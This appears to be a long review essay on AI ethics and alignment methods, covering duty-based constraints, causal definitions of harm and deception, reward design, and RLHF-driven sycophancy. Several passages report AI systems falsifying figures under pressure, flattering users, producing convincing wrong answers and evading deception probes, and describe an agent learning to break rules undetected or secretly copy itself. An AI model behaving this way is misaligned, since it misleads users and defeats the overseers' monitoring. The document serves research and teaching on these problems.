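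It doesn't guarantee that the rules are good. Dargasz writes that a robot that pushed one person off the bridge to save another, because it had learned to put rescue first, would arguably be reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, especially because the person it pushed would then be drowning too. The rules as written also ignore probabilities. The robot has the same two obligations when it has a small chance of bumping into someone and a swimmer will almost certainly drown as when it will almost certainly bump into someone and the swimmer might be fine.

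Kim, Hooker and Donaldson proposed another way to combine principles with facts in 2021. They write an action plan as an act and the reasons meant to justify it. Ethical principles stated in formal logic then imply a "test proposition", a factual claim that must be true if the plan is ethical. Suppose an ambulance service plans to use sirens on every journey because they save time. A principle like Kant's universal-law test yields the proposition that drivers would still give way if all ambulances did this. Data about drivers can show whether that is true.

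This division is clearly useful because it uses data only to answer the factual question, and data about what people do or prefer can't establish what they ought to do. As with Singh's theorem prover, however, someone has to write down the plan and its reasons first.

### Whether duties make AI safer

Many people find duty-based rules attractive for safety because an AI system can't trade them away. A system that maximises good consequences might harm a few people to help many, or make a disastrous mistake in working out what would help. If certain acts are ruled out, neither a large reward nor a clever argument can make them worthwhile. Absolute constraints are also easier to apply, because the system doesn't have to predict all of an act's consequences to know that the act is forbidden.

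In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that rules written as constraints break down when situations are ambiguous or change, and that single rewards hide moral trade-offs. They would rather train stable habits, such as honesty, that persist when incentives change. Their proposed design still begins with a filter for non-negotiable constraints, then chooses between a policy based on virtues and one based on outcomes.

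Absolute constraints are hard to apply under uncertainty. There is always some chance that a delivery robot will injure someone, so a constraint that allowed no risk would keep it parked. Makarova and Abbas write probabilities into their constraints and suggest taking the thresholds from the failure rates of a system's parts. If the limit applies to each journey, small risks add up. At a 0.1% risk per journey, the chance of at least one injury in 1,000 independent journeys is about 63%. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much risk to accept, which is close to weighing harm against benefit again.

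D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, makes the more fundamental objection that moral alignment and safety don't imply each other. He calls an AI system morally aligned if plausible moral rules guide most of what it does, and safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few unbothered researchers is safe but behaves badly. A system that follows a respectable moral theory could be dangerous if the theory recommends something terrible.

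Many versions of deontology, the family of theories based on duties, forbid harming people, but D'Alessandro thinks that standard versions carry risks of their own. Some of these risks are connected with anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. One familiar argument for that view starts from the premise that causing harm is much worse than failing to provide a benefit, and adds that every life includes some harm and that nobody can consent to being born. Few people accept the conclusion, but a powerful system might if it applied the principle consistently.

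He gives several reasons for putting safety first when it conflicts with moral alignment. Extinction is irreversible, while developers can usually undo a precaution. There may be no true moral principles, or people may have good non-moral reasons to protect humanity. They might owe humanity a kind of loyalty that an impartial theory leaves out. People will also never be sure that a system is acting on the right principles. They would have to trust the principles themselves, the training, the system's ability to apply the principles, and its shortcuts where it can't apply them exactly. If each had an independent 90% chance of being sound, there would be about a 66% chance that all four were.

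D'Alessandro claims only that safety should take priority when the risk of catastrophe is great enough. His argument targets moral theories that guide most of an agent's behaviour, so it does little to weaken the case for narrow prohibitions. A ban on helping anyone make a biological weapon, for example, doesn't commit a system to a general view about harm and benefit. Such a ban is useful because it covers so little, but this also means it can't make the rest of the system's behaviour good.

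### When a model acts against its own judgment

All these methods assume that an agent with the right moral standard will act on it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this assumption on small open language models, using the kind of comparison suggested earlier for the chess experiment. Each model chose what to do as a character in a story and, in a separate conversation, chose from the same options what that character ought to do.

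In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and the hospital will receive a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, if the figure is below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

Overall, in 19% of the scenarios with a clear result, the model usually took the option it had judged wrong. Reblitz-Richardson had selected these scenarios partly by how the model acted, so the figure isn't an estimate for moral choices in general. When he removed the pressure from the same stories, the rate was 10%. Part of that 10% probably comes from the format, because the model could reason before giving a judgment but had to act immediately. The effect of pressure was only just detectable in this count of scenarios, but it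 was clearer in the probabilities the model assigned to the options, at about 5 percentage points.

Whether the gap appears seems to depend on post-training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained from the same starting weights. Across the whole set, the test also detected no gap in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or in GPT-OSS-20B when it answered without reasoning.

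Asking the models to think about what was at stake before acting reduced the gap. Compared with asking for a neutral restatement of the story, it lowered the probability of the wrong option by about 8 percentage points for OLMo-3 and by 35 points for Llama. OLMo-3 rarely finished its reasoning within the limit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson also tried adding a sentence that named the norm to the restatement, without reasoning about it. This lowered the probability by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of reasoning, although the true share could be from 18% to 64%.

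In nearly all these scenarios, the option that followed the norm also did less harm. To separate following the norm from reducing harm, Reblitz-Richardson used 264 more scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule would let someone outside the conversation suffer a loss. The model could follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which would obey the rule but come too late to help.

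Reasoning made all three models Reblitz-Richardson tested less likely to protect the person. OLMo-3 moved towards following the rule. Llama moved towards contacting the approver, but the effect was only about a seventh as large as in the original scenarios, which may mean the harm had some influence on its answers. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to prevent the loss in 140 of 258 scenarios when it answered at once, but in only 65 after reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of the scenarios and would have broken the rule in nine.

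## Causal definitions of harm, intention and deception

A model that has to choose between obeying an approval rule and sparing someone a loss needs some way to recognise harm. The same injection can save one patient and kill another, and people can mislead each other with true sentences, so a list of forbidden movements or sentences isn't enough. Several researchers have therefore tried to define harm, intention and deception by cause and effect, so that an objective could penalise harm however the agent brought it about.

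### The same patient with and without treatment

These definitions rely on structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and a rule for calculating each variable from the ones that point to it. A small medical model might have arrows from "treatment" and "constitution" to "survival". The doctor chooses the treatment. Constitution is an unobserved background variable, such as whether the patient has an allergy, and the model includes only its probabilities.

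If a patient took a drug and died, a doctor could use this model to ask whether the patient would have lived without the drug. The doctor first uses the death to narrow down the patient's constitution, then changes the treatment to "none" while keeping the constitution the same, and applies the rule for survival again. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. No trial can check it directly, because the same patient can't both take the drug and not take it.

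Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, used such models to turn a common philosophical account into a formula. On that account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Leaving out the context, the harm from action $a$ with outcome $y$ is:

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^{*}}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^{*}\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^{*})-U(a,y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is a default action, such as giving no treatment, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced, and $U$ is the affected person's utility. The maximum assigns zero harm when the default would have been worse, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. To judge an action in advance, the agent averages $h$ over the possible outcomes.

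Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. In the causal model, the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated, so 10% of patients (0.5 × 0.2) die from treatment 2 but would have lived without it.

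| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues replace the utility $U$ with $U-\lambda h$, where $h$ is harm and $\lambda$ is the agent's aversion to it. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$, so an agent with any positive $\lambda$ prefers treatment 1, as doctors do.

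Penalising harm differs from ordinary caution. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the certain $10. Depending on the penalty, it changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because it tries to reduce the market's swings. An assistant that penalises harm, compared with leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return. But it chooses the certain $10 only if $\lambda$ is above about 12, and otherwise multiplies her investment by 20.

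Using a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole based on trial data, Richens and colleagues found that lowering the dose below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

### Why outcome data are not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on actions and observed outcomes avoids needless harm in every environment. If the allergy in their example affected only patients whom the disease would have killed anyway, treatment 2 would still save 80% of patients but would harm nobody. An objective that uses only the outcomes would have to give the treatment the same score as in the original example.

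The theorem supports using counterfactuals but also reveals their main practical weakness. Survival rates alone show only that the harm from either treatment is between 0 and 20%. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the causal model is unknown. This is safe, but it gives both treatments a harm of 20%, which removes the difference that motivated the definition.

Harm can be easier to estimate in narrow problems. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers systems that give a human expert a set of possible answers. Such a system can do harm only when the expert would have been right without it. Under certain assumptions, its designers can estimate or bound the average harm from existing data and keep it below a chosen limit. An assistant that gives open-ended advice to millions of people has no comparably simple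 record of what they would have done without it.

### When the default decides

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's utility ends up below the default.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

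They give the example of a diner who considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, a reasonable default includes the tip, so the diner harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the diner only failed to benefit him. The causal diagram and the utilities can be identical in both places.

In Richens and colleagues' definition, the harm an action causes also depends on the default action it is compared with. Suppose a patient dies after receiving no treatment. If a doctor had a duty to give treatment 1, the default is to give it, so the doctor's failure to treat counts as harm. For a passing stranger with no such duty, the default is to do nothing, and the harm is zero.

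Both groups of researchers regard this flexibility as an advantage because people disagree about defaults, for example over euthanasia. But the designer of a training objective then has to decide what people owe each other before the program can calculate any harm. The formula applies that decision consistently, which is useful, but it can't correct a bad decision.

The two accounts also treat causation differently. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp where rebels were about to kill everyone. If we simply compare the bombing with not bombing, the drone did no harm, since the refugees would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to be held fixed in the comparison, such as that the rebels did not kill the refugees, and so conclude that the drone harmed them. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by counting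 only the drone's direct effect, but the modeller has to choose which effects to count.

In the two-treatment example, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) calculates that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, instead of 0% and 10%. The 16% are patients who die after treatment 1 but would have survived with treatment 2. The 20% apparently include everyone killed by the allergy, even those the disease would have killed. Richens and colleagues object that people normally call a medicine that fails to cure someone ineffective, not harmful.

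They also offer a counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and his officer doesn't try to save him. One enemy sharpshooter would have fired if the officer had tried, and another fires because he doesn't try. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter doesn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so by Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed the soldier. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. This looks like a fault in the definition, much as the drone is a problem for the simple comparison.

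Even with an agreed default, whether an action counts as harm can depend on which options the modeller includes. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its designers assumed that drivers need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If the model's only other option is to do nothing, which would have led to a worse crash, the car did not "strictly" harm him. Bob replies that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert, and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him.

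A default that changes with each comparison causes another problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a case with three options for tuberculosis:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die; 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis; 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics; 1/6 recover without side effects |

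Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A hospital that changed its standard treatment after each favourable comparison would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which can't rank them in a circle. Their example counts the patients who are worse off but ignores how much worse off they are. The formula by Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss, and a harm-averse agent using it would switch only if expected utility rose. All three options have an expected utility of 3.5 when the six outcomes score 1 to 6, so this agent would not switch.

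### Penalties for side effects

A designer who can't list everything a robot should leave alone might penalise every change it makes to the world:

$$r'(s_t)=r(s_t)-\beta\,d(s_t,b_t)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, and $d$ measures how far the state $s_t$ is from a baseline state $b_t$. The distance might depend on how many situations the agent can no longer bring about. The designer still has to choose the baseline, even though this approach seems to avoid moral questions. From 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind studied this choice with small games, some with conveyor belts.

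| Baseline | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent stops a person from eating a dish on the belt, because eating it would change the world |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the belt, then puts it back to be smashed |
| The world if the agent did nothing at the present step | The agent pays nothing further for damage it has already set in motion |

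The vase case shows why a counterfactual baseline isn't enough by itself. The vase would have broken without the agent, so breaking it after saving it restores the baseline. People would object because saving the vase was the task, and undoing a finished task isn't careful. A designer could add that judgement to the baseline, but a general penalty was meant to avoid such additions.

### Intention as a reason for acting

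Harm depends on what an action causes, whatever the agent was trying to do. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by the outcomes that gave the agent its reason to act. In the simplest version, an agent that chose action $a$ intended outcome $o$ if guaranteeing $o$ would make some other action $a'$ just as good:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',\,o\text{ guaranteed}]\geq\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]$$

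Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that resists being switched off so it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, since it wouldn't resist if it were sure to stay on anyway. When an agent has several reasons, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would together make the alternative as good. Someone may donate to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce their taxes, but be unwilling to donate for any one of these reasons alone. They intend all three outcomes, but they don't intend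 to receive the charity's newsletter.

The calculation of intent uses the agent's own beliefs about the world. If Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, he did not intend that death. The result also depends on how the modeller draws the causal diagram. In the closeness problem, whether a terror bomber intends civilian deaths depends on whether the modeller places the deaths on the causal path to surrender or treats them as a side effect.

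Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that an evaluator can test by changing the environment and watching how the agent adapts. They prove that this version matches the one based on beliefs and goals if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that the agent would still choose the best policy after such changes. They apply the testable version to reinforcement learning agents and language models, though language models are often not robustly optimal.

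Two experiments described earlier come close to this test. In the MONA loan task, the model hid the applicant's nationality even when the monitor rewarded mentions of it, so avoiding a penalty can't have been its main reason for hiding it. In the data-entry tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, most models stopped inventing answers once they could skip the impossible task, which suggests they had invented them to finish it. The second experiment isn't a clean test of intention, because the permission to skip also gave the models more information about what the user wanted.

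### Deception with a true sentence

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, combine intention with a definition of belief that also uses only behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. Agent $S$ then deceives agent $T$ about a claim if:

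1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes the claim, and it is false;
3. $S$ does not believe the claim.

Suppose an AI sales agent tells a buyer, "A mechanic checked the brakes in March." This is true, but the agent knows that the mechanic found them unsafe and that nobody repaired them, so it doesn't believe they are sound. The buyer pays as though the brakes were sound, and would have refused after seeing the mechanic's report. The agent would have been just as willing to show the report if the sale had been guaranteed, so it intended to cause the purchase. All three conditions hold, although the statement wouldn't violate a ban on false sentences. If the agent had believed the brakes were sound, the third condition would fail and this would be a mistake rather than deception.

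This short definition is probably too broad. Suppose the buyer already thinks the brakes are sound, and the agent secures the sale by offering a discount, without mentioning the brakes. The agent still intentionally causes the purchase, and the other two conditions still hold. Some people would call its silence deceptive, but the agent did nothing to produce the false belief. The traditional definition, which Sahbane and colleagues also cite, requires the deceiver to cause the belief intentionally.

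Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't depend on what the deceiver believes, so it is easier to apply to language models, whose beliefs are hard to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context can easily alter what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The sales agent might be lying about a real car or playing a dishonest seller in what it takes to be fiction.

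### Removing the incentive to use a route

A designer can also remove the reason to deceive or manipulate, instead of penalising that behaviour afterwards. Richens and colleagues describe path-specific objectives, a method that Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt published in 2022. For an agent that recommends articles, the causal diagram has two paths from the recommendation to clicks. The recommendation affects clicks directly, and it also changes the user's opinions, which affect later clicks.

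Ordinary training rewards clicks gained through both routes. A path-specific objective calculates the clicks as if the user's opinions had developed under a default recommendation $\bar a$:

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[U\big(Y(a,H_{\bar a})\big)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the number of clicks and $H_{\bar a}$ is the opinions the user would have had under the default. Suppose a balanced article gets 5 clicks today and doesn't change the user's opinions, so the user clicks 5 times tomorrow. An angry article gets 4 clicks today but makes the user more partisan, and gets 9 tomorrow. Ordinary training favours the angry article, which gets 13 clicks in total, over the balanced one, which gets 10. If the user's opinions are held at their default, the angry article gets only 5 clicks tomorrow, so its total falls to 9 and the balanced article is favoured.

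The method removes the agent's incentive to change the user's opinions, but the agent may still change them. If the angry article earned 7 clicks today, the agent would recommend it under either objective, and the user would still become more partisan. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, changing the user's opinions would then be a side effect, not something the agent intended. To protect the user's opinions whatever the agent's reasons, a designer also needs to penalize the agent for changing them.

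Sahbane and colleagues tested the idea in two small games. In the first, a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. A weak defender would rather retreat, but a defender who always stands firm looks strong and avoids attack, so a weak one deceives the attacker without saying anything. When training removed the defender's influence on the attacker's decision, the defender learned to retreat when weak.

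In the second game, one player sees a hidden number and can earn points only by influencing the other player's bet. Removing that influence also removed honest advice, so the agent learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues did better with a shield that checked each improved policy for deception and rejected any that failed. The agent then learned the best honest policy in both games. But the shield tested the policy in every situation, started from a policy already known to be safe, and assumed the other player's policy was fixed. These conditions are realistic in a game with a few moves but hardly realistic in a conversation with a person.

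### Rewards that read internal states

A reward based on what an agent says and does still can't directly identify the agent's reasons. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), evaluators can only approximately infer an AI system's beliefs about the harm it causes from its behaviour. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this gap could be disastrous for some future systems.

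In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, as nearly all current ones do. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. If an undetected lie earns 1 point and a detected lie loses 10, lying has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below about 9%. Training therefore reinforces lies that the evaluator misses. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn that breaking rules undetected is generally good, and eventually to act on this in serious ways, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet.

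Byrnes thinks human social instincts work differently because people can get a reward or a penalty from a thought. Someone may feel pride or shame just by imagining what a friend would think, even if the friend will never find out. Byrnes compares this with a fear of spiders, in which knowing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant, as well as seeing it. If only the sight were unpleasant, people could solve the problem by closing their eyes. A similar reward for an AI system would use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to respond to what the system is thinking as well as what it does.

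Byrnes's argument mainly concerns future agents that learn nearly everything by reinforcement. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he accepts a language model's kindness as some evidence of good motives, because the model learned most of its behaviour from human text, but he argues that this evidence weakens as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that specification gaming increased after reinforcement learning, which fits that concern but doesn't show that the models had learned to conceal a general disregard for people.

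The obvious way to build such a reward is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and subtract points whenever it detects deception. This could catch the sales agent's true but misleading sentence. But the model might learn to represent its deception in a form that the probe misses, just as it might learn to evade any other monitor whose output affects the reward. Developers would also lose the probe as an independent check, since a low reading could mean either honesty or successful evasion.

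Byrnes recognises a general version of this problem. The more closely training fits an agent's motives to its reward, the more it also fits them to the reward's errors. Stopping this process early might help, but he considers a simple cut-off too crude, and the agent's motives would then depend heavily on what it happened to learn first. Human social rewards are also not entirely benign, since Byrnes's own example of pride includes the pleasure of mocking a stranger's unfashionable jeans.

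The probe also needs correctly labelled examples of deception to learn from. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains that labelling is hard because the label depends on what the model believed, which role-play or a change of context can leave unclear. A probe trained on obvious lies might learn to recognise false sentences, and then miss the seller who says only that a mechanic checked the brakes.

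## Inferring the intended objective from people and written principles

A reward function often fails in new situations because its designer wrote it with other situations in mind. An agent could allow for this by treating the reward function as evidence of what the designer meant, instead of as a complete definition of the goal. People's choices between two answers and principles written in ordinary language can also serve as evidence.

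### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works well on a map with only those kinds of terrain, but it has no penalty for lava, which she never considered. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward literally, it drives straight through.

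Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many squares of each terrain the robot crosses. The probability that Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$ when the true weights are $w$ is then:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

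Here $\tilde M$ is the training map, and $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature counts of a robot that follows Alice's reward on that map. The product $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$ is therefore how good the robot's behaviour really is, and $\beta$ is how reliable Alice is as a designer. Bayes' rule reverses the formula, so that the robot can work out what Alice probably wanted from what she wrote:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

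$P(w)$ is what the robot believed before it saw Alice's reward. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, so a candidate for the true reward becomes more likely only if Alice's choice serves it better than her alternatives would have.

The training map has no lava, so the formula multiplies the weight on lava by a count of zero everywhere it appears, and the weight has no effect on the result. If the robot started with no information about whether lava is good or bad, it still has none, even though Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0.

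Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, each step costs 1, and the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The robot can take a four-step route across one square of lava or an eight-step detour:

| True weight of lava | Route across the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |
| Worst case | −4 | 2 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. If it maximises average reward, it crosses the lava just as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. The same rule would make it avoid a pot of gold Alice never mentioned, and they suggest that the robot should eventually ask her about such things.

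The method also helps with a simple kind of gaming. In another test, two sensors always gave matching terrain readings during training, but on some new squares one indicated the target and the other indicated grass. Alice's reward used only one of the sensors. A reward based on the other would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In the boat-racing game, points and winning might similarly match during training but differ in new situations.

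In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still largely avoided lava when Alice's reward used the raw measurements. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier mistook some lava for the target and discarded the uncertainty before the robot could reason about it.

The maps were small, and the method needs both a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward and a description of the situations the designer considered. That description is easy to write for a map with three kinds of terrain, but presumably very hard to write for an assistant that answers questions about anything.

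### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models usually collect evidence from many people instead of interpreting one designer's formula. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then adjust the language model to earn higher scores without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model usually minimises this loss, averaged over the comparisons:

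$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is about 1.31, so training pushes the two scores towards the order the person gave. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the adjustment of the language model as follows, with $k$ for the strength of the training:

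$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac1k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The KL term measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the earlier one, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The ideal solution multiplies the earlier probability of each reply by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)}$$

This explains how a slight bias in the comparisons can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user states something false, and the earlier model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, its reward is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. With the same rater preference, the trained model agrees 27% of the time when $k=1$ and 66% of the time when $k=5$.

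The size of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose the agreeing reply in 54% of comparisons overall, but the correcting reply gets the higher average reward, because the reward has to reflect how strongly they rejected the dangerous reply.

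Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

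Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They prove that the right amount would stop training from increasing such agreement while changing the policy as little as possible. But a program would have to detect the agreement, which people can express through tone or omission, so the penalty would depend on another proxy.

### Approval as a surface description

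When people reward replies they approve of, training measures their approval, which can differ from what the developer wants, just as the height of a Lego block can. The best-known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

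OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor check on the reward because both measured what users like. The thumbs-up ratings came from the same people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest in this situation, since a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer agreement.

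People don't necessarily prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons, separating cases where the user was right from cases where agreement was a mistake. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the user, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where real users voted, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries to study their values. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

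Much of the raters' preference for agreement occurred where the user was right, which isn't a fault. But when users made false moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The raters and prompts also differed, so this doesn't prove that the instructions caused the gap, but it suggests that developers could reduce the bias by changing whom they ask and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three collections, but by Shapira and colleagues' formula, even a small bias could matter if training optimized strongly enough.

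A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

### Whether training makes errors harder to notice

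Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval causes a worse problem by making wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

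Training made people approve more of the models' work but hardly improved its accuracy. On the story questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the first and from 47% to 70% with the second. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

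Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code. It cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they fixed these faults in the setting with the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gaming disappeared.

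The correction doesn't fully explain the original result either. When Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the gaming didn't return. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other settings. They accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training has that effect. Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models.

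### From a rubric to a reward

A comparison records which reply someone preferred, but not why. A rubric states the reasons in advance, so a developer can read and correct them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. A language model wrote the criteria from a reference answer and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, each label had a fixed weight, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria a reply met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

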